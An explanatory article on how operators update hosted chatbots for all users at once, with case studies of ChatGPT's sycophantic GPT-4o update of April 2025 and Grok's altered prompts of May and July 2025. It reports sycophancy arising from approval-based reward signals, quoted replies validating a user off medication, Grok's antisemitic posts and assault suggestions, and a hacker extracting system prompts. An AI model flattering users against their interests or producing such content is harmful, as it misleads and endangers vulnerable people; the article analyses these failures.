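# Single updates to deployed AI models that reach all users at once

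## How one AI service is run and changed for all its users

A hosted AI service is a program that a company runs on its own computers and that people use over the internet, through a website, an app or another company's software. The best known is ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI. Google runs Gemini, Anthropic runs Claude and xAI runs Grok. Each service is built on a large language model, which is a very large set of numbers, called weights, used to compute a likely continuation of a piece of text. The company can replace the model, or adjust anything around it, and from then on its users get the changed service. This lets the company fix problems quickly, but a mistake can also reach all users before most of them know that anything has changed.

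Installed software, such as a word processor, is stored on the user's own disk, and each copy changes only when new files arrive on that machine. Owners can often delay an update or keep using the old version for years. A chatbot app instead sends the user's words to the operator's data centre, where the model computes an answer, and then displays it. The user has no copy of the model, is not asked to accept a new one, and cannot go back to the old one. On 28 May 2026, for instance, OpenAI announced that it would retire two older models, o3 and GPT-4.5, from ChatGPT. Paying customers who still preferred them got 90 days' notice for o3 and 30 days' for GPT-4.5, and could not keep either in the app afterwards.

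### The parts an operator can change

A chatbot that looks like a single product is made of several parts. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) sort the changes companies make after release into three groups: changes to the model, changes to the system around it (instructions, filters, search, tools, routing, the amount of computing spent on an answer), and differences between the products through which people use it, such as the consumer chatbot and the version for developers. Any of these can alter the answers while the model's public name stays the same.

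The model itself is the slowest part to change. Developers first train a base model on a large body of text, then post-train it, which turns it into an assistant with a particular behaviour through further training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) clearly describes this process for ChatGPT. OpenAI published this postmortem, an operator's account of what failed, why, and what it will change, after withdrawing an update that had made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning prone to agree with, flatter or validate users at the expense of truth or the users' own good.

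Post-training at OpenAI begins by teaching the new model to imitate a broad set of ideal answers, some written by people and some by other models. Reinforcement learning follows. The model writes answers to a prompt, OpenAI scores them by combining several separate scores called reward signals, and training adjusts the weights to make higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Some reward signals measure whether an answer is correct, helpful or safe, or fits the company's written rules of behaviour. Another measures whether users like it.

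The relative weight of the training signals matters as much as which signals are used. Suppose, with invented numbers and a plain weighted sum, that answer A scores 0.9 for correctness and 0.5 for user approval, while answer B scores 0.6 and 0.9. If correctness counts for 80% of the total, A wins by 0.82 to 0.66. If the two count equally, B wins by 0.75 to 0.70, and training now pushes the model towards answers like B, even though the correctness signal itself is unchanged.

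Moving a model's weights also means moving a lot of data. One of OpenAI's openly published models, gpt-oss-120b, has roughly 120 billion weights, which take up about 240 gigabytes at 16 bits each. The hosting company Together AI serves it in a four-bit format, as Abraham and Bucknall note, which reduces it to about 60 gigabytes. This compression, called quantization, can affect the model's answers, so it also counts as a change to the model. Every machine that will run a new version has to load it, and the operator cannot take all its machines out of service at once. In April 2025, when OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, the rollback took around 24 hours, which the company said was to keep the service stable.

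A system prompt is a set of written instructions that the operator places before every conversation, usually unseen by the user. The model gives these instructions precedence over what the user types. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) gives the example of a system prompt that forbids copyrighted content, which makes the model refuse a user's request for a picture of Mario and Luigi rescuing Princess Peach. Since the instructions are in ordinary language, an operator can change them by editing the text, without retraining the model. Within months, Anthropic changed Claude's prompt from allowing creative writing with sexual or violent themes, within limits, to ruling out graphic content of that kind. xAI edited Grok's prompt several times in a single week of July 2025. Engineers call this kind of change a configuration push, in which the operator sends new settings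 or data, rather than new program code, to systems that are already running.

Safety filters are separate programs, often small models known as classifiers, that check what users type or what the model writes and block what they classify as forbidden. For example, Microsoft's Azure applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own developer service does not have, so the same GPT-5 model behaves differently in the two places, as Abraham and Bucknall point out. An operator can retrain a classifier or just change the threshold at which it blocks.

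Routing determines which model answers a user's request. In March 2026 OpenAI added a smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, to ChatGPT. People on the free plan and the cheaper Go plan could select it from a menu. For everyone else, it automatically replaced the larger GPT-5.4 Thinking once they reached a usage limit.

Memory adds details from earlier conversations to the model's input, and search adds web pages. Neither changes the model's weights, but both can change the tone and content of its answers. OpenAI found cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

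The most important default setting is the model's personality. OpenAI conceded in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its short first statement on the withdrawn update, that a single default could not suit every preference among hundreds of millions of people. Users could already write custom instructions, and OpenAI promised a choice of several default personalities, but anyone who never opens the settings still gets the default.

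| Part | What the operator has to do | Time to reach all users |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Train and test a new version, then load it across the fleet | Hours to about a day, once the version exists |
| System prompt | Edit a text | Minutes |
| Safety filters | Move a threshold, or train and load a new classifier | Minutes for a threshold, hours for a classifier |
| Routing | Change a rule, if the other model is already running | Minutes |
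| Memory and search | Switch a feature or change what it retrieves | Minutes for a switch, longer for a new search index |
| Default settings | Change a stored value | Minutes |

These figures are orders of magnitude. The one for weights is based on OpenAI's dates from April 2025. Neumann and colleagues write that a text edit to the prompt can take effect instantly. OpenAI made such an edit late on a Sunday night as a quick fix while it prepared the full return to the old model, but it did not publish how many minutes the edit took to spread. The remaining rows are inferred from how much data has to move. An operator may also choose to roll out a change more slowly than its systems allow.

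### From candidate to rollout

A new model normally passes through a series of checks before everyone gets it. In the form that OpenAI described in May 2025, the order was roughly this:

1. Engineers test many small adjustments separately and then combine them into one candidate. GPT-4o had five major updates to its personality and helpfulness in its first year in ChatGPT.
2. The candidate goes through evaluations, fixed sets of test questions or tasks that staff run on a model before or after release. Some cover mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. The safety evaluations could stop a launch, but they dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. OpenAI also measured hallucination (invented facts) and deception, though more to follow progress than to block a release.
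3. Experienced staff talk to the model at length and judge whether it feels right. OpenAI's informal name for this is "vibe checks". Models that may be the most capable yet also undergo red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke dangerous behaviour.
4. An A/B test follows: a small random share of users gets the new version, and the company compares them with the rest. It counts thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, looks at which of two answers people prefer, and watches how much they use the product.
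5. If the results look good, the company rolls the model out. In a staged rollout it releases the model to growing shares of users, with a check before each increase.
6. Monitoring continues after release, through user feedback and internal measurements.
7. If something is wrong, the operator can order a rollback, which returns all users to an earlier version.

Steps 4, 5 and 7 depend on routing, in which two versions of the model run side by side and the operator sets what share of conversations goes to each. A staged rollout protects users only if the pauses between increases are long enough for faults to appear. OpenAI began releasing its April 2025 update to GPT-4o on a Thursday and finished releasing it to all users on Friday. The two days of monitoring that OpenAI mentions came after that.

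That sequence applies to models. Much less is public about how companies test a new system prompt. Neumann and colleagues observe that developers rarely report systematic evaluations of their prompts, and that operators seem to design and modify them ad hoc. If they are right, changing the system prompt, one of the fastest changes an operator can make, is also among those with the least documented testing. Companies may test prompts without publishing anything about it.

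For services like these, an update reaches all users "at once" when a single decision by the operator moves everyone to the changed version within minutes to about a day, without any action by users. During a model rollout, two people who type the same question can get answers from different versions, and neither has a reliable way to tell. Users do not make the decision to update and cannot decline it.

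### Snapshots and aliases

An update may not reach every user at once, because many people use these models through other companies' products. A shop's help desk or a programming tool may run on an OpenAI model through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. Each request names a model, and the kind of name determines whether an update reaches the product.

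A snapshot is a fixed, dated version of a model. OpenAI offers developers snapshots so that performance and behaviour stay consistent. An alias is a name that the provider can point to a different version, so the model a developer's program uses can change without any change to the program. GPT-4o had both in early 2025. According to OpenAI's list of models, the alias chatgpt-4o-latest pointed to whatever version of GPT-4o was then running in ChatGPT. The name gpt-4o was also an alias, but it had pointed to the same version for months. According to a post in the OpenAI forum thread *Why Does OpenAI's API Struggle to Match ChatGPT's Commercial Response Quality*, it still pointed to the snapshot of 6 August 2024, while chatgpt-4o-latest had received an update the week of the post.

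A help desk that had specified the August snapshot would therefore have kept the same model through the April 2025 update, even as the shop's employees got the new one in ChatGPT. An edit to ChatGPT's system prompt would not have affected it either, since businesses that build on the API write their own instructions for the model. If the help desk had used chatgpt-4o-latest instead, it could expect to receive each new ChatGPT model as it came out. In March 2025 the software developer Simon Willison (2025) called that alias risky to build on because it tended to change without warning.

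OpenAI has kept the arrangement under a new name, chat-latest. Its documentation page, *Chat Latest*, describes an alias that follows the current "Instant" model in ChatGPT and warns that the underlying snapshot will change regularly. OpenAI's *Changelog* records one such change on 24 June 2026. The company recommends GPT-5.5 instead for products in regular use. Google's auto-updated aliases similarly lead to the latest stable Gemini model, and Abraham and Bucknall counted ten documented releases in nineteen months under a single DeepSeek name, deepseek-chat.

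Customers rent a snapshot, so the provider still decides when to retire it. Different hosts may retire the same model at different times. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's hosting service listed it until 10 September. The service can also change while the model's weights stay fixed, because the provider can alter a filter in front of the model. A snapshot therefore protects customers from retraining of the model in the consumer app, but protects them less from changes to other parts of the service.

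### How many people one decision covers

Consumers have no such protection, and there are many of them. When OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update in April 2025, it said 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. That October its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced more than 800 million (Tech.eu, *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman*, 2025; OpenAI event page, 2025). CTV News reported 900 million for late February 2026. That summer it reported that OpenAI had announced more than a billion active users, without specifying whether this was a weekly count. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives a figure of 1.2 billion weekly users on 29 September.

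DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* relays in Chinese the most recent figures, which Bloomberg reported in early December 2026. More than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, and more than 100 million of them pay. One decision about ChatGPT's default model can thus affect about 2.4 times as many people as in April 2025. The weekly count is an upper limit on how many people a one-day fault could affect, because not everyone opens the app every day. The share who pay, about one in twelve, matters because only paying users could still select o3 and GPT-4.5, through a menu in the settings, when OpenAI announced the models' retirement in May 2026.

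## ChatGPT's retrained model of April 2025 and its withdrawal

OpenAI finished rolling out the faulty version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT's users on 25 April 2025. People complained right away that the chatbot now praised almost anything they told it, including plans that could hurt them, and OpenAI had withdrawn the version by 29 April.

This fault is better documented than most of its kind. OpenAI published a short statement on 29 April and a postmortem on 2 May. Later that year, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) drew on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Staff called the April version HH. When OpenAI withdrew it, the company restored the late March version, called GG.

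### How the training came to favour flattery

HH combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when engineers tested them separately. According to OpenAI, these included better use of user feedback, changes to memory, and fresher data. The update also added a reward signal computed from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. This was sensible because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people click thumbs-up both for good answers and for ones that are merely pleasant to read.

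Until then, what OpenAI calls its primary reward signal had held sycophancy in check. The company has not described that signal further. It believes the combined changes weakened the signal's influence, and that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data probably amplified the shift because users sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer. Adding a new signal leaves each of the others with a smaller share of the total score, so flattery could increase without anyone at OpenAI deciding to reward it more.

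An invented example shows how two changes that are harmless on their own can do harm together. Suppose someone asks whether to leave a steady job to sell candles. The candid answer sets out the risks, and the flattering answer calls the plan inspired. The main signal gives the candid answer 0.8 and the flattering answer 0.5. One change adds a thumbs signal, which counts half as much as the main signal and gives the candid answer 0.3 and the flattering answer 0.7. The other change lets the flattering answer draw on memory to praise things the user did months ago, which raises its thumbs score to 1.0.

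| Set-up (invented numbers) | Candid answer | Flattering answer | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main signal only | 0.80 | 0.50 | Candid |
| Memory change only | 0.80 | 0.50 | Candid |
| Thumbs signal only | 0.80 + 0.15 = 0.95 | 0.50 + 0.35 = 0.85 | Candid |
| Both changes | 0.80 + 0.15 = 0.95 | 0.50 + 0.50 = 1.00 | Flattering |

Engineers who test these changes one at a time will approve both, even though the combination favours flattery. Giving the thumbs signal more than three quarters of the main signal's weight would have the same effect even without memory. Reinforcement learning repeats such comparisons over many prompts, so a small margin is enough to change the model's behaviour if it consistently favours the same kind of response. OpenAI has not published its real scores or weights. It offered its explanation as an early assessment, saying that each change "may have" contributed,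 and the role of memory is the least certain part of that explanation.

Another weakness of thumbs data is that the person rating the answer also asked the question. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who suspects that sycophancy arises when the same person writes the prompt and labels the answer. The would-be candle seller has something to gain from hearing that the plan is inspired, while a stranger comparing the two answers about candles does not. Schulman called the question understudied, so his view is a well-placed researcher's hunch rather than a finding.

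It is not entirely clear how new the use of thumbs data was. In its first statement, OpenAI described the data as an ordinary part of how it teaches its models, but in the postmortem it presented the data as an addition made in this update. Willison took the postmortem to mean that the data had never shaped the model in this way before, which surprised him because OpenAI had been collecting it for a couple of years. Both of OpenAI's accounts can be true if the data had earlier entered training by some other route.

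The model did not need a long-term aim to behave this way. Each click rates one answer, and training on clicks makes answers like the well-rated ones more likely. Staff found HH too eager to keep a conversation going, but a model trained to give pleasing replies will do that one reply at a time, without a plan to keep people hooked. OpenAI attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback. If anyone was considering what users would do the next day, it was the company, when it chose which version to release.

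### Why the checks let it through

OpenAI's engineers made many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different training recipes, kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, and tried those with some ChatGPT users. Four employees told the Times that users preferred the answers from one version, HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. By then, the product team under Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, was treating how often users returned as an important measure.

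The offline evaluations, including those on behaviour, also generally looked good, but no evaluation in the launch process measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were working on related issues, such as mirroring (copying the user's manner) and emotional reliance, but the company had not yet added that work to the launch process.

The A/B test was unlikely to catch the model's flattery. In such tests OpenAI counts thumbs-up clicks, among other things, and the new reward signal had trained the model to attract those clicks, which flattery helps it do. A larger trial would only have made the company more confident in the wrong conclusion.

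Members of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, talked to HH and thought it felt off, worked too hard to prolong the conversation, and validated users in over-the-top language. OpenAI wrote that some expert testers had indicated that the model "felt" slightly off, but some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. It said sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in the hands-on testing. According to three of the Times's sources, however, Model Behavior had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

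The two accounts are hard to reconcile. OpenAI wrote its account a week after the release, with its reputation at stake, and the reporters relied partly on anonymous staff recalling events from months before. Statements by Sam Altman, the chief executive, at the time fit the Times's account slightly better. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that by 26 April he had conceded that the new version "glazes too much" (slang for flattery) and promised a fix, though he may have learned of the problem from the first complaints.

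So OpenAI had to choose between good test results and the unease of a few testers. It launched the model, and a week later called this "the wrong call". Willison thinks the biggest mistake was letting the automated evaluations and A/B tests outweigh the human checks. That is easier to see in hindsight. Experienced testers will feel uneasy about many new versions, and a company that let any of them veto a release would release very little. A measurement of the trait that bothered the testers would have helped OpenAI decide, but it had none.

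Critics think OpenAI should have had a sycophancy evaluation. A researcher had described the risk of "sycophant models" in 2021, and Anthropic, a competitor, built an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), written by four former US government technology officials, points to two public sets of test questions on sycophancy. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, tells them not to be sycophantic. In *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025), Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said it was concerning to see the company deploy a model so clearly at odds with its own goals for it.

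Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that work on tests for sycophancy was under way and needed speeding up. This is a weak defence, since OpenAI had already identified sycophancy as a behaviour to avoid and could have borrowed other people's tests. But a test might not have been enough. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now*, Adler held that OpenAI "definitely should have had tests for sycophancy" and then asked what they would have shown. He had warned Goldman that a model trained not to flatter may learn only to avoid obvious flattery.

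Georgetown Law also notes that people left OpenAI's safety teams during the previous year, and that the Financial Times reported two weeks before the launch that the company had cut the time and resources for safety testing. This is plausible background, but it does not explain this case very well, because the people responsible for judging the model's tone were still there and objected.

### From release to withdrawal

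| Date (2025) | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts to roll out HH |
| Friday 25 April | The rollout reaches all users, and Altman announces the update on X |
| Sunday 27 April | Altman calls the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying"; late that night OpenAI changes the system prompt |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts to restore the previous version |
| Tuesday 29 April | Free users are back on the previous version after an overnight change; Altman says paying users will follow later in the day |
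| Friday 2 May | OpenAI publishes its postmortem |

The release was quick, with the last group of users getting HH perhaps a day after the first. During the withdrawal, paying users kept it for some hours longer than free users. Most people had it for three to four days, but it ran with its original instructions for only about two and a half of those, from Friday until late on Sunday.

OpenAI gave users little explanation of what had changed. In its announcement of 25 April, it mentioned memory and better problem-solving in science and mathematics, and said it hoped the model would feel more intuitive. The Decoder remarked that, "as usual", there was no official list of changes. OpenAI had said earlier that it lacked good methods for tracking and describing small changes in a model's behaviour, and had called its updates an "artisanal, multi-person effort". It later conceded that it had not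 proactively announced the update because it had expected it to be fairly subtle, and that its release notes had lacked detail.

The Sunday night patch led to some confusion about the cause. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, wrote that the company had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects" and had now found an antidote. OpenAI did not publish the old or new system message, but a well-known hacker called Pliny the Liberator got the model to reveal both, and Willison compared them. The old message included the line "Try to match the user's vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking." The new one told the model to be direct and to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

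OpenAI confirmed that the "vibe" line in the prompt was not the cause, although it had looked like the cause for a day or so. Other observers reported that the line had been in the prompt for much longer. The patch could only be a stopgap. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive cited by The Decoder, explained that instructions do not simply switch off a tendency once training has built it into the weights. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report on GPT-4o's successor, later stated more generally that system prompts are easy to modify but affect a model's output less than post-training does.

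### What HH told people

The answers that drew complaints ranged from silly to dangerous. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025) reports, citing Mashable, that the chatbot seemed to reassure someone who had saved a toaster rather than three cows and two cats. Fortune described a screenshot in which ChatGPT enthusiastically encouraged a person who felt like both "god" and a "prophet".

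The reply that worried people most went to a user who wrote that they had stopped taking their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." Another user said that after an hour of conversation, the model began insisting that the user was a divine messenger. Georgetown Law, which collected both accounts, also mentions an allegation that ChatGPT supported plans for terrorism.

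Most of this evidence consists of screenshots and posts. Some users were trying to catch the model out, and outsiders usually cannot see the earlier conversation or the user's personal instructions. People also post their most striking answers, so the collection doesn't show how common such answers were. But the general pattern is not in doubt, because OpenAI itself wrote that HH had gone beyond flattery to "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions".

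### The restored version and the longer harm

GG, the March version that OpenAI restored, had a similar fault. Altman complained on 27 April about "the last couple of GPT-4o updates", and the Times confirms that these included GG. OpenAI could have gone back further, but according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, it kept GG because it did not want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

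OpenAI told users that they now had a version with "more balanced" behaviour, which was probably true compared with the withdrawn model. The company had also adjusted the system prompt, so users got the earlier model with new instructions, not exactly the ChatGPT of early April. But OpenAI's chief executive had just called that earlier model too sycophantic, and it was again the default for hundreds of millions of people until GPT-5 replaced it in August.

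The gravest harms linked to ChatGPT cannot all be attributed to HH. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, nine of whom went to hospital and three of whom died, but the cases span months and several versions. In March, before HH existed, Altman and other executives were receiving strange emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing the mysteries of the universe to them. Adam Raine, a Californian teenager whose parents have sued OpenAI, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide that same month and died on 11 April, two weeks before HH's release. Other people spent many hours a day with the chatbot through the spring and summer, mostly after OpenAI had withdrawn HH.

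HH can be tied to a few days of bad advice to a very large number of people. Some of them may have been harmed by it, but none of the deaths or hospital stays that the Times counted can be attributed to HH from what the reporters published. It is also unclear how many of the crises ChatGPT caused. After the launch of GPT-5, OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With a user base of that size, many people in crisis will be talking to any version, however well it behaves.

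The evidence that the series of updates caused harm is stronger than the evidence against HH alone. The strange emails began around the time of GG and earlier updates that had increased use of ChatGPT, and their senders described the same eager, validating manner that Model Behavior later objected to. Independent experts, including psychiatrists at Stanford, compared GPT-5 with 4o in October 2025 and judged GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems. If the versions before and after HH did much of the damage, the problem lasted for months and the rollback ended only its most conspicuous few days.

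### The missing measurements

No independent measurement of HH seems to exist. Outsiders had only a few days to make one, either in the app or through the alias chatgpt-4o-latest, and they can no longer do so. According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), OpenAI never released a dated snapshot of the later GPT-4o versions. The newest dated snapshot is from November 2024, and the company removed the alias on 17 February 2026.

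Later studies test other versions. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of how ChatGPT responds to people who seem to be losing touch with reality, compared 4o and GPT-5 in October 2025 and found GPT-5 less sycophantic, though still substantially so. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 Reddit posts and about 140,000 comments on flattery and agreement from July to December 2025. Their study also shows that users' memories of the updates can be unreliable, as one Reddit user recalled that the April release of 4o had been objective and that the model became sycophantic only after May.

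The GPT-5 system card compares GPT-5 with GPT-4o on sycophancy. OpenAI scored each model's answers to a fixed set of messages, chosen to resemble real use and to tempt a model into flattery, with lower scores better. "The most recent GPT-4o model" got 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model 0.052. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophantic answers were 69% less common with GPT-5 among free users and 75% less common among paying users. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list no retrained GPT-4o between the rollback and August 2025, so the GPT-4o in this comparison was most likely the version restored by the rollback. The figures suggest that the restored version had plenty of room for improvement. They don't show how much worse the withdrawn version was, since neither the card nor the postmortem gives it a score.

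### OpenAI's promises and what became of them

The most important commitment in OpenAI's two statements was to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B test looks good. OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy before release, offer some versions early to volunteers in an opt-in "alpha" phase, give its testers' conversations more weight, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. Three months later Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone to verify them.

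OpenAI introduced the sycophancy test with GPT-5 in August 2025 and also used the sycophancy score as a reward signal in training. This directly addresses the fault in HH, whose training rewarded users' approval with too little to counteract it. It also makes the published improvement harder to interpret, because a model trained to do well on a score can be expected to do well on similar tests. In October, OpenAI added evaluations on mental health and emotional reliance. It reported that, with advice from more than 170 mental health experts, it had cut unsatisfactory responses in such conversations by 65 to 80%.

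Outside evidence on the result is mixed. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared many companies' models and found that every one gave users more supporting than opposing considerations, with no significant trend since 2024. About 65% of the models were less sycophantic than the study's baseline, which averaged GPT-4o and a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.2. The average does not show how GPT-5.2 compares by itself, but it makes it hard to believe that OpenAI has moved well ahead of other companies.

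OpenAI has partly kept its promise about communication. The release notes now record small changes that would once have gone unmentioned, such as a new personality prompt in January 2026 and an update that March to reduce teaser phrases like "You'll never believe". They also record a mistake in January 2026, when OpenAI unintentionally lowered one of the settings for how long a model thinks, which it did not restore until 4 February. OpenAI had also promised to communicate known limitations, but the entries for updates to the everyday chat model in February, March and May 2026 describe improvements but no known limitations. Users did get the promised choice of personalities, with labels such as "candid", "quirky" and "friendly". The release notes do not make clear whether any default model went through the alpha phase.

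In its first statement, OpenAI also planned to give more weight to "long-term user satisfaction". The effect of this depends largely on how OpenAI measures satisfaction. Whether people come back the next day is a longer-term signal than a click, and HH did well on it. In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" inside the company, telling staff that the safer GPT-5 was not connecting with users. The memo he linked to set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. Daily use is a reasonable business measure, but it doesn't show whether a model is flattering its users.

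OpenAI's promise to block launches is the hardest to check, since a version it holds back leaves no public trace. Two later cases give some idea of how the company acts in practice. In June 2025 it acted quickly, but only after release, when it withdrew a version of a smaller model, o4-mini, less than a week after deploying it because automated monitoring had detected more answers with flagged content.

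The other case is from 6 August 2026, when OpenAI gave ChatGPT new default models. The safety report, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), has sections on mental health and emotional reliance but none on sycophancy, although the company may still test for it internally. In long simulated conversations about self-harm, which OpenAI designed to be difficult, the share of replies that broke its policy rose from 3.3% with the previous default model to 9.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol, the new model for paying users. OpenAI launched the model anyway because trials with real users had shown no increase in bad responses on self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance.

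As in April 2025, reassuring results from live users outweighed a warning from another source. In OpenAI's favour, its live trials this time looked for the harm in question, not just for signs that people liked the model, and it published the unfavourable result on launch day. Yet OpenAI had promised to block launches over bad behaviour "even when metrics like A/B testing look good", which seems to describe a situation much like this one. The company said it would keep monitoring the model and investigate why the two kinds of test disagreed.

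## Grok's changed instructions in May and July 2025

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, malfunctioned twice in 2025 after its instructions changed. In May, someone edited the instructions without permission, and Grok began bringing up South Africa in answers about baseball. In July, a software update restored a set of retired instructions, and Grok publicly praised Hitler for part of a day. xAI has not acknowledged any retraining in either case, whereas GPT-4o began flattering people after OpenAI trained a new version of it.

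Both faults were in one Grok product, the reply bot on X. Anyone on X can write "@grok" in a post, and the bot answers with a post of its own. Musk merged X, formerly Twitter, with xAI in March 2025.

### How a few lines change every answer

A language model gives an answer y with probability P(y | s, c; θ), where s is the system prompt, c is the conversation so far and θ is the model's weights. Retraining changes θ, while editing the system prompt changes only s. Because s comes before every conversation, the edit shifts the probabilities of every answer, including answers to questions the editor never thought about.

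According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, the Times put 41 political questions to Grok through the API, repeating them with different system prompts that xAI had used. When asked whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to answer without "neutral statistics" under the prompt of 16 May 2025. Under the prompt of 6 July, it answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents. By 11 July, xAI's edits had moved the answers to more than half of the questions further right. Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination, however, so there are limits to how far a prompt can override the model's training.

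A prompt edit affects as many answers as a new model does, and in principle it needs as much testing. But testers can work on a new model while engineers prepare its release, whereas a prompt edit is ready as soon as someone has typed it, so any testing delays it. Companies also use the prompt for urgent repairs, as OpenAI did with its Sunday-night patch to GPT-4o, and someone fixing a fault in a hurry is unlikely to wait for a full round of evaluations. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* cites Drew Breunig, who read Claude's 17,000-word system prompt and found many "hotfixes", snippets that Anthropic had apparently added to fix problems discovered after release.

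An xAI employee could change Grok's prompt without anyone else's approval. In February 2025, users noticed that the prompt included an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". xAI engineer Igor Babuschkin said an employee had added the line "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation", according to Fortune. xAI removed it after users pointed it out, and Babuschkin concluded that "the system is working as it should". His description is fair if the system relies on the public to read the prompt, but that safeguard works only after release, and only if the public can see the prompt Grok is actually using.

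### The unauthorised edit of 14 May

At about 3:15 am Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed the reply bot's prompt to make it give a specific response on a political topic. For several hours, people who asked about the streaming service HBO Max, cuts to Medicaid or a baseball pitcher's salary got paragraphs about "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim for which there is no evidence. xAI called the edit an "unauthorized modification" that violated its policies, but did not name the person responsible. Some people suspected Musk because of the hour and because he often makes similar claims about South Africa, but there is no public proof of who made the edit.

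xAI conceded that the person had got round its existing code review for prompt changes, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reported, and it promised three things. It would add checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review. It would set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. And it would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, where the public could comment on "every prompt change that we make to Grok", in the wording that IT-Online reproduced.

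### The old instructions that came back on 7 July

On 4 July Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". Over that holiday weekend the company added two instructions to Grok's published prompt (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). The first was to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and the second was not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated.

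xAI dates the start of the fault to about 11 pm Pacific time on Monday 7 July, when it updated "an upstream code path" for the reply bot. This seems to mean software that prepares the bot's input before the model receives it. The update had an unintended effect: it added a block of deprecated instructions, ones that xAI had retired, to what the model read before each reply.

On Tuesday 8 July, Grok replied to an account named Cindy Steinberg that had called children who died in a flood at a Texas summer camp "future fascists". Grok suggested that people with such surnames, "often Jewish", kept turning up in anti-white activism. When a user asked which historical figure would best deal with this, it named Hitler, and it told another user that he would use camps. It called itself "MechaHitler", a name from a 1992 video game. It also gave detailed suggestions for breaking into an X user's house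 and sexually assaulting him. Members of Congress from both parties wrote in the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), published by Senator John Hickenlooper's office, that Grok had repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour.

Grok also told a user that Musk's recent changes had "dialed down the woke filters". This is poor evidence of what had changed, although many people quoted it as a confession. A chatbot has no reliable information about what its operator has changed, and it will produce a plausible explanation when asked for one.

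xAI disabled the bot at about 3:13 pm Pacific time, a little over 16 hours after the update, and X deleted some of the posts. The next day Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated". That night xAI launched its next model, Grok 4, as it had planned before the incident. The apology came on 12 July, late on Friday evening in parts of the United States. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes much of it, and a Dutch web page, *groks instructies*, reproduces the whole statement, including the retired instructions.

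There were eleven of them, and most look harmless. They told the bot to reply in the language of the post, to give no links and to make clear when it was guessing. To find the damaging ones, xAI's staff ran ablations, tests in which engineers remove one part of a system at a time and check whether the fault disappears. They blamed three lines, which Willison also reprinted:

- a line telling Grok to be blunt, which added that "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct";
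- a line telling it to work out the "tone, context and language of the post" and to reflect them in its answer;
- a line telling it to answer "just like a human" and "keep it engaging", without repeating information already in the post.

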